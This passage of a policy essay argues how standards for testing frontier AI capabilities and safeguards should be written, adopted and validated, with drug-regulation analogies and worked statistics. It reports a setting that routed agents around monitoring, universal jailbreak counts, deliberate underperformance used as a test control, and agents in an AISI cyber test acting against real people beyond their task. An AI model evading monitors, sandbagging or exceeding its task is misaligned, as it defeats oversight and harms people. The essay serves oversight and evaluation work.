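Only regulators can now adopt an ICH guideline. For AI, a public tester such as CAISI or the EU's AI Office would adopt the standard, and developers would have no vote. The tester should also be free to amend the final text, which ICH regulators have little power to do. This protection fails if officials can't tell a weak test from a good one, or if they approve whatever the drafting group sends because they have no staff who could write an alternative. Where testing is voluntary, a developer can also ignore a standard it dislikes.

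Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit write standards for the auditors who test AI systems. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, but the government would have final approval of the standards. They base this on the US board that has overseen companies' financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

The ICH's regulatory chair can call discussions for regulators only. An AI drafting group could copy this by having an official as chair and excluding developers from discussions of thresholds. The closed meeting would be hard to staff because so many qualified experts have ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. If that leaves too few experts, they would let recent developer employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. The same compromise would suit a drafting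 group.

### What the public can read

The ICH publishes its drafts for comment. An AI tester should publish the scope, the method, the reasons for the threshold and all comments on the draft, and keep secret only the test questions and any details that would help an attacker. It should go further than the ICH on dissent. The ICH lets the chair decide which disagreements to document, but an AI drafting group could let any member file a dissent, which the tester would have to publish.

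Redaction is the weak point, because a developer could hide an embarrassing objection by calling it sensitive. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest a rule for evaluators' reports that would also work here. Developers may ask for narrow redactions, but the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

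### Whether the test works

Industry chose the compounds for validating the engineered mice. The AI equivalents of those compounds are the reference models on which testers try out a new evaluation, and the evaluator should choose them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, including internal research models and models adapted for particular customers, and that an audit may cover only the best-behaved one. The evaluator therefore needs a full list of these versions, and someone has to check that the list is complete.

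In the ICH's prospective study, companies recorded their predictions before the rat results came in. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI audits, with the questions, metrics and success criteria fixed in advance. This is harder to enforce for AI because a rat study takes two years, while a developer could run an automated evaluation overnight and file the result as a prediction the next morning. Predictions are more credible when the test is slow and visible, such as a trial with people.

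E14 also required a positive control with an effect close to the threshold of concern. An AI test could include a model that a trial has shown to help novices only slightly more than the threshold allows. A second control could be a capable model that testers have told to underperform. If the test clears that model, then clearing other models can't rule out that they were underperforming too.

For the most dangerous abilities, there may be no positive control (a model known to have the ability), and nobody should build one just to check a test. Harmless stand-in tasks avoid this problem, but someone then has to show that success on the stand-in is evidence of ability on the dangerous task.

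### Who pays

Industry funded and ran the mouse validation. AI developers could also pay for testing, provided somebody else decides how to spend the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first instalment, a questionable choice because the developers under test fund the Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would instead have an independent body accredit and fund evaluators.

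A pool also solves the problem of an evaluator depending too heavily on one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often worry about an auditor's independence once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator that worked only for five frontier developers and earned the same from each would get 20% of its income from each. A ban on paying for favourable results wouldn't help much, because the evaluator would still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying evaluators by the end of 2026.

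### When the rules expire

The ICH left its original text on clinical trials in place for about 25 years, but an AI standard should have an expiry date, and so should individual test results. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change counts as material. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and require a new review whenever a developer deploys an updated version.

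If the whole standard had an expiry date, a developer could stall the renewal until there was no test left. It would be safer to put the expiry date on relaxations. For example, a rule that lets developers skip a trial should end after a year unless the tester renews it.

Fast revision should also make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen one. The tester could tighten a rule immediately and take comments afterwards, but would have to validate any loosening first. A hasty tightening might block harmless models, so it should also lapse after a few months unless the evidence supports it.

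### Dividing the work

These protections don't settle how much of the standards developers should write. Developers should probably help write the public rules on method and elicitation, while outsiders alone set the thresholds and write the held-out tests. This uses developers' expertise where it counts most and keeps them away from the questions their models will have to answer.

Some organisations already write about methods without setting thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum has published its members' approach to outside assessments, including how assessors can confirm a developer's claims or add expertise the developer lacks. NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance on automated testing.

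The outsiders would include virologists and security specialists as well as evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues would add a small group of intelligence officials to share what they know about real attackers, so that the tests are realistic but the government doesn't write them.

Developers would still have a say in the parts of the standard they didn't write. They could comment publicly on a proposed threshold, like anyone else. After a test, they could also challenge faulty questions. Even a respected test can contain many of these, as SWE-bench did. The evaluator would show developers the disputed questions and then retire them.

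Held-out questions can also leak during a test if the model runs on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions without permission. They also suggest planting marked items in the test so evaluators can later check whether a model was trained on the test.

### Can anyone separate methods from thresholds?

A serious objection to this division is that whoever controls the test method can affect whether a model reaches the threshold, even if someone else sets it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders set the alarm threshold at 60%. A model scores 52% when it gets one attempt at each question and 68% when it can make ten attempts and submit the best. If the developer persuades the drafting group to allow only one attempt, the model won't trigger the alarm.

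The objection is correct, but the damage can be limited. Outsiders can define the threshold by what happens to people, such as how many more novices complete a task with the model's help. They would use reference models to convert that threshold into a test score, but only after the drafting group had settled the method, and would recalculate the score whenever the method changed. Outsiders should also set the minimum amount of elicitation, which developers could add to but not reduce. As under E14, a noisy result should count against the model.

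Developers would still have some influence. A developer could argue for a method so expensive that the public tester can afford to run it only once, and a tester without good engineers may not notice when a small change in method requires a new pass mark. The division works only if the outsiders understand the method well enough to recalibrate it.

### A worked example

Suppose the current standard requires a trial with people before a model is released. (The numbers here are invented.) Novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for dangerous work. Some can use the model, while the others have only internet search. In the search group, 20% finish. Outsiders have decided that a model is dangerous if it raises the share who finish to 35% or more.

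A trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so a developer proposes to replace it with an automated test that takes an afternoon. The cheap test may well be good enough, but the developer would also save a lot of money if everyone believed it was.

The public tester picks the reference models from several developers. Those that the trial shows help novices too much are the positives. At least a third of the positives should be only slightly above the threshold, because obvious cases make a test look better than it is. The cheaper method for E14 was also much less reliable near the threshold.

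The calculation that showed the mouse validation was weak also gives the number of positives the tester needs at 95% confidence.

| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Positives needed if the test misses none | Positives needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The tester has to choose a row and a column beforehand. If it planned for 14 positives and then added eight more after a miss, the test would get a second chance to pass.

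Positives are scarce, but if the trial stays compulsory during the validation, the tester can collect them with little extra work by running the automated test alongside trials that developers must do anyway. With ten positives a year, reaching 14 would take about 17 months, and reaching 29 would take almost three years. By then the models may have changed so much that the result is out of date.

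A tempting shortcut is to test several versions of each model. But versions of one model tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than separate models would. If there are $N$ versions in total, $m$ of each model, and the results for versions of the same model have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Six versions of each of eight models make 48, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only about 14. The tester would have a sensitivity of about 80% to show for them, where 48 unrelated models without a miss would have supported about 94%.

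The tester first sets the pass mark using a different batch of models. Before each trial starts, the tester runs the automated test on held-out questions and records whether the model passed. The developer separately records what it expects the trial to find and lists any similar tests it has already run. If the developer withdraws a model after this point, the tester counts it as a miss, because developers would otherwise tend to withdraw inconvenient models.

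Suppose the tester has chosen to require 14 positives and no misses. If the automated test clears a single model that the trial finds dangerous, the proposal fails and the trial stays. The tester also throws out any round in which the test clears a positive control, including the model told to underperform. False alarms reduce the savings but don't block the proposal, because a model that fails the automated test goes on to the trial.

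Even a perfect result would justify less than the developer asked for, because the test could still miss one dangerous model in five. The tester might therefore excuse a model from the trial only if it scores far below the pass mark, and limit that permission to one year. The tester would also run the trial on a random fifth of the excused models, and suspend the permission if any of them proved dangerous. With ten excused models a year, that is only two trials, so a flaw could go unnoticed for some time.

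The developer would have helped design the automated test and might eventually save most of its trial costs, but it would not have chosen the models, the pass mark or the number of misses allowed.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence the result deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Usual length | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
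|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

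They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

AAL-1 is too low for a dangerous-capability test meant to clear a model, because poor elicitation is the most obvious reason for a falsely reassuring score. The worked example would need at least AAL-2, where auditors look for deliberate underperformance and check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. Only AAL-3 and above require someone other than the company to fund the audit.

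The levels describe how thoroughly auditors check a developer against a set of criteria, but don't specify who writes the criteria. Auditors may draw them from regulations, outside experts and the developer's own commitments. An AAL-3 audit could therefore establish with great confidence that a developer had met a lenient threshold it set for itself.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The standard dates from December 2025, and the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. As Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, payment can't depend on the findings, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and they can choose their own metrics, elicitation and criteria for success.

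The evaluator's freedom to choose the test method provides one of the most important protections, since the developer can't dictate the method. But the evaluator could still choose a weak test.

Critics also doubt the independence rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the employment question in AEF-1 covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the "No" on the assessment's checklist was still correct. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

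Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. For instance, Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

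These gaps look easy to fix with a longer look-back period and a rule on job offers. They also show that developers aren't the only self-interested authors. Evaluators wrote AEF-1 to govern evaluators, who need to be able to hire from developers and keep working with them. A public body should adopt the rules on conflicts of interest too.

### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring. An outsider with ordinary access probably would not have found that.

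After the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessment in September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want several evaluators at each company, full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving such access and would publish its results.

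OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six people will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the limits of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

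So far this work mostly concerns how developers monitor their own AI agents and whether models behave as intended. Charnock and colleagues mention dangerous capabilities only as a further use, for which working on site would be more secure than remote access. Embedded assessors could still enforce the protections that are hardest to check from outside. In the worked example, they could look for models missing from the developer's list, test questions in its training data, and private trial runs it failed to declare.

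Embedded assessors could become too close to the developers that host them. Kalkar and colleagues think that embedding makes it seem normal to evaluate on the developers' terms. Charnock and colleagues would rotate assessors and have coworkers who aren't embedded review their findings. Nuclear plants and the largest US banks have had resident inspectors for years, but those inspectors work for regulators, which can keep them there whether or not the company wants them.

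Giving assessors access also doesn't set a standard for them to apply. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A developer might claim, for example, that its cheap test catches dangerous models as reliably as the trial, but assessors can falsify that only if someone has already decided how many misses are too many.

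## Which procedural protections would carry over to tests of a model's safeguards?

Most of the protections would carry over, but developers need to be more involved in a safeguard evaluation than in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer builds its own safeguards and usually knows where they are weakest, while testers without that knowledge can waste weeks on the parts that work well. Because developers are more involved, it is more important that they have no part in deciding the verdict.

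The standard is also harder to write because people who want to misuse a model share what works and keep trying. A written list of attacks goes out of date, and a developer could pass by blocking only the attacks on the list.

The result also depends on how much time the testers have. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. Suppose the time rose from one hour to 40. If the standard set a ten-hour limit on testing, the older model would fail and the newer one would pass. With a 100-hour limit, both would fail.

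A test that every model fails can't separate good safeguards from bad ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows how to calculate how well a test separates them. Suppose a team of testers gets past 90% of inadequate safeguards and 10% of adequate ones. If the team can't get past a new model's safeguards, the odds that they are adequate rise ninefold. If the team got past 85% of adequate safeguards instead of 10%, the same result would raise the odds by only half. A standard should therefore set its pass mark as an amount of effort, such as the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

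### Five choices that decide how strict the standard is

**Testers' skill.** FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published a minimum standard for safeguards, written by people outside the AI developers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues applied it in July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built fixed attacks by combining known techniques. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks.

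| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A rule that only requires testing the safeguards against attack would allow either column. Even the expert's attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique from February 2026 that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The two clean rows are good news about common attacks, and Timm and colleagues don't claim more.

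**Time and access.** OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards. How much that is worth depends on who the testers were and what they could see. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests weighting the hours:

$$\text{weighted hours} = \sum_i h_i\,\iota_i\,\alpha_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of hours that tester $i$ works, $\iota_i$ is a weight for independence and $\alpha_i$ is a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and ordinary outside access as 0.2, so 5,000 hours of ordinary access would count as 1,000 hours of full access. The weights are placeholders, and the proposal would also discount hours that duplicate other testing. But a minimum in weighted hours would stop a developer from meeting the standard by buying a lot of testing from testers with very little access.

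In a safeguard test, forbidden content that gets through should be enough to count as a failure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that stop as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether anybody could use it or could have found as much through a web search. That criticism is fair for capability tests, but requiring proof of real-world help in a safeguard test would create a loophole. The dangerous-capability evaluation has already covered whether the model can help.

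Scoring errors can also change a test's result. Timm and colleagues checked their automated scorer against human reviewers and found that it missed about 24% of successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The standard also has to measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

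Testers need a record of which safeguards run in each deployment, and the right to check it, so they can tell whether the version they tested is the one in use. A developer can change the safeguards on a hosted model at any time, so a good result for a prototype may not apply to the product. A good result for the public version also doesn't cover every other use, as Anthropic's lapse with its contractors showed.

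A rule on how quickly a fix must be retested should also require the retest to cover more than the weakness that the developer fixed, because a change can help in one area and leave problems in others. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four fields.

Developers know things that testers need for all five choices, but they shouldn't make the final decision on any of them.

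| Choice | What the developer should contribute | What others should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' skill | Training on how the system works | Who the testers are and the minimum skill |
| Time and access | Design documents, prototypes, versions with some safeguards switched off | Minimum hours and access, and when to stop |
| What counts as a failure | Examples of borderline requests and of harmless ones that look suspicious | The definition, the scoring and the pass mark |
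| Tested and deployed versions | Records of every configuration and change | Whether the versions match |
| Retesting | An explanation of the fix and what else it might affect | The deadline and the attacks to use |

### What 300 clean attempts can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and it holds every time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the safeguard's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 failures. Testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

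The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But attackers learn from each refusal, and once one finds an attack that works, others can copy it. The failure rate could then rise from under 1% to over 75% in a day, with no change to the safeguard.

Testers' own attempts aren't independent either. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and bases each on the last, Kaur counts that as one trial. Suppose the 300 attempts came from ten testers, who worked separately and made 30 each. That is ten trials, so the upper bound is

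$$1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

The same clean record is therefore consistent with one in four equally skilled and persistent attackers getting through. It puts no upper limit on the success rate of attackers who are more skilled or who make more than 30 attempts.

Timm and colleagues' results have a similar limit. None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which gives an upper bound of roughly 0.3% on the rate of universal jailbreaks among such attacks. But an attacker needs only one, and their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, of which about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

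A positive control would show how far to trust a clean result. The developer could supply an older version of its safeguards with a known weakness, without telling the testers which version it was. If most testers missed that weakness, finding none in the new version would be little evidence that it had none. An evaluator should choose the weakness from the developer's full records, because the developer would be tempted to pick an obvious one.

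Developers could also report their results better with almost no extra effort. Kaur looked at nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested.

### AISI's principles

AISI published its principles in February 2025, after consulting developers and other organisations. They come with a template of questions and set out five steps:

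1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming.
2. It lists its safeguards. Some stop harmful output, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and others keep the rest effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence, for example from simulated attacks. Third parties should either produce the evidence or review it.
4. It plans regular reassessments.
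5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outsiders and publishing a redacted version.

This process is sensible, but it isn't a complete standard, because AISI only recommends it and it has no pass mark. The developer also makes the most important decisions, at the beginning and the end. A developer could set itself an easy requirement in step 1 and then follow the other steps perfectly. A public tester could turn the principles into a standard by setting the requirement and judging the evidence itself, while leaving the choice of safeguards to the developer.

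### What the joint tests found

AISI and CAISI have tested safeguards together with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Both companies described the work in September 2025.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off account bans so testers could continue after being caught. AISI looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week from May to August 2025.

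AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. By OpenAI's account, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would normally get an attacker banned.

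CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. Only after further analysis did it find otherwise and develop an attack that worked about half the time. With a tighter deadline, CAISI might well have stopped at its first conclusion. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though its account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

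Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work. Anthropic gave the government testers design documents, several versions of its filters, and models with none, some or all of the safeguards. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, and in one case it redesigned part of the system because a patch would have blocked only one example of a broader weakness.

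These tests are probably the best evidence for close cooperation. The testers found things they would have struggled to find from outside, and the companies wanted them to succeed. But the companies decided what access to give, and OpenAI's own policies defined biological misuse in its tests. The public also learned the results from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the access was deep enough for the work and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither company published failure rates from before and after the fixes.

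Helping a developer improve its safeguards is also a different job from deciding whether they are good enough. After months of weekly meetings, testers may want the project to have worked, and the developer will have seen their attacks. A separate team should therefore make the final judgement, using attacks the developer hasn't seen. The regulators in the rat study took a similar precaution by using staff who weren't the main reviewers of a drug's real application.

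The access also depends on the goodwill of both the developer and the government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the White House's September request to withhold models from AISI concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Between the request and the reversal, a standard that required testing by AISI would have been impossible to meet.

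### Monitoring after release

Drug companies must keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. They generally have 15 calendar days to tell regulators about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Regulators can then change the label, ask for more studies or take the drug off the market. Japan relied on this monitoring when it accepted smaller trials under E1.

Monitoring should work even better for AI safeguards, because people attack them constantly and a developer can often see the attempts. Fifteen days would be too slow, though, when a working jailbreak can spread online in hours. An AI version might work like this (the deadlines are only suggestions):

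1. Within three days, the developer tells the public tester about any universal jailbreak it learns of, any safeguard that wasn't running and any serious misuse. The details stay confidential, but the tester publishes a summary once the developer has fixed the problem.
2. The tester warns other developers, whose safeguards may have the same weakness. As Timm and colleagues point out, an attacker whom one model turns away can try another.
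3. Within two weeks, independent testers retry the attack on the repaired system, along with variations and a sample of older attacks. If the developer can't have a fix ready by then, it restricts the affected uses of the model.
4. The tester checks whether the safeguard had passed the standard's test for that kind of attack. If it had, the tester must revise the standard or explain publicly why it won't.

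The fourth step matters most for the standard because each incident then provides evidence about the test's sensitivity. The ICH did something similar when it added the heart drug's missed warning sign to its cancer-testing guideline.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that serious incidents and material changes trigger investigations, with the terms of access agreed beforehand. The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in shows why those terms matter. METR and the research group Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

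During one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber capability tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, though this was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. AISI resumed most of its testing around the end of September. A safeguard standard needs similar precautions, because testers often work with versions of a model that have some protections switched off.

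The White House's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times' account gives no deadline or penalty, and doesn't make clear whether a jailbreak would count.

Incident reports can miss successful attacks because attackers don't report them. A developer that looks less hard for failures will also have fewer to report. The rule should therefore penalise developers for reporting failures late or hiding them, not for the number of failures, and it should provide for paying outsiders to keep looking. Anthropic says its public bounty programmes, which reward people for finding weaknesses, bring in many varied reports.

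None of this works well for models with open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't repair their copies or see how they use them. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training by users might undo the effect. An open-weight model would therefore need to pass a harder test before release, in which testers could retrain it.
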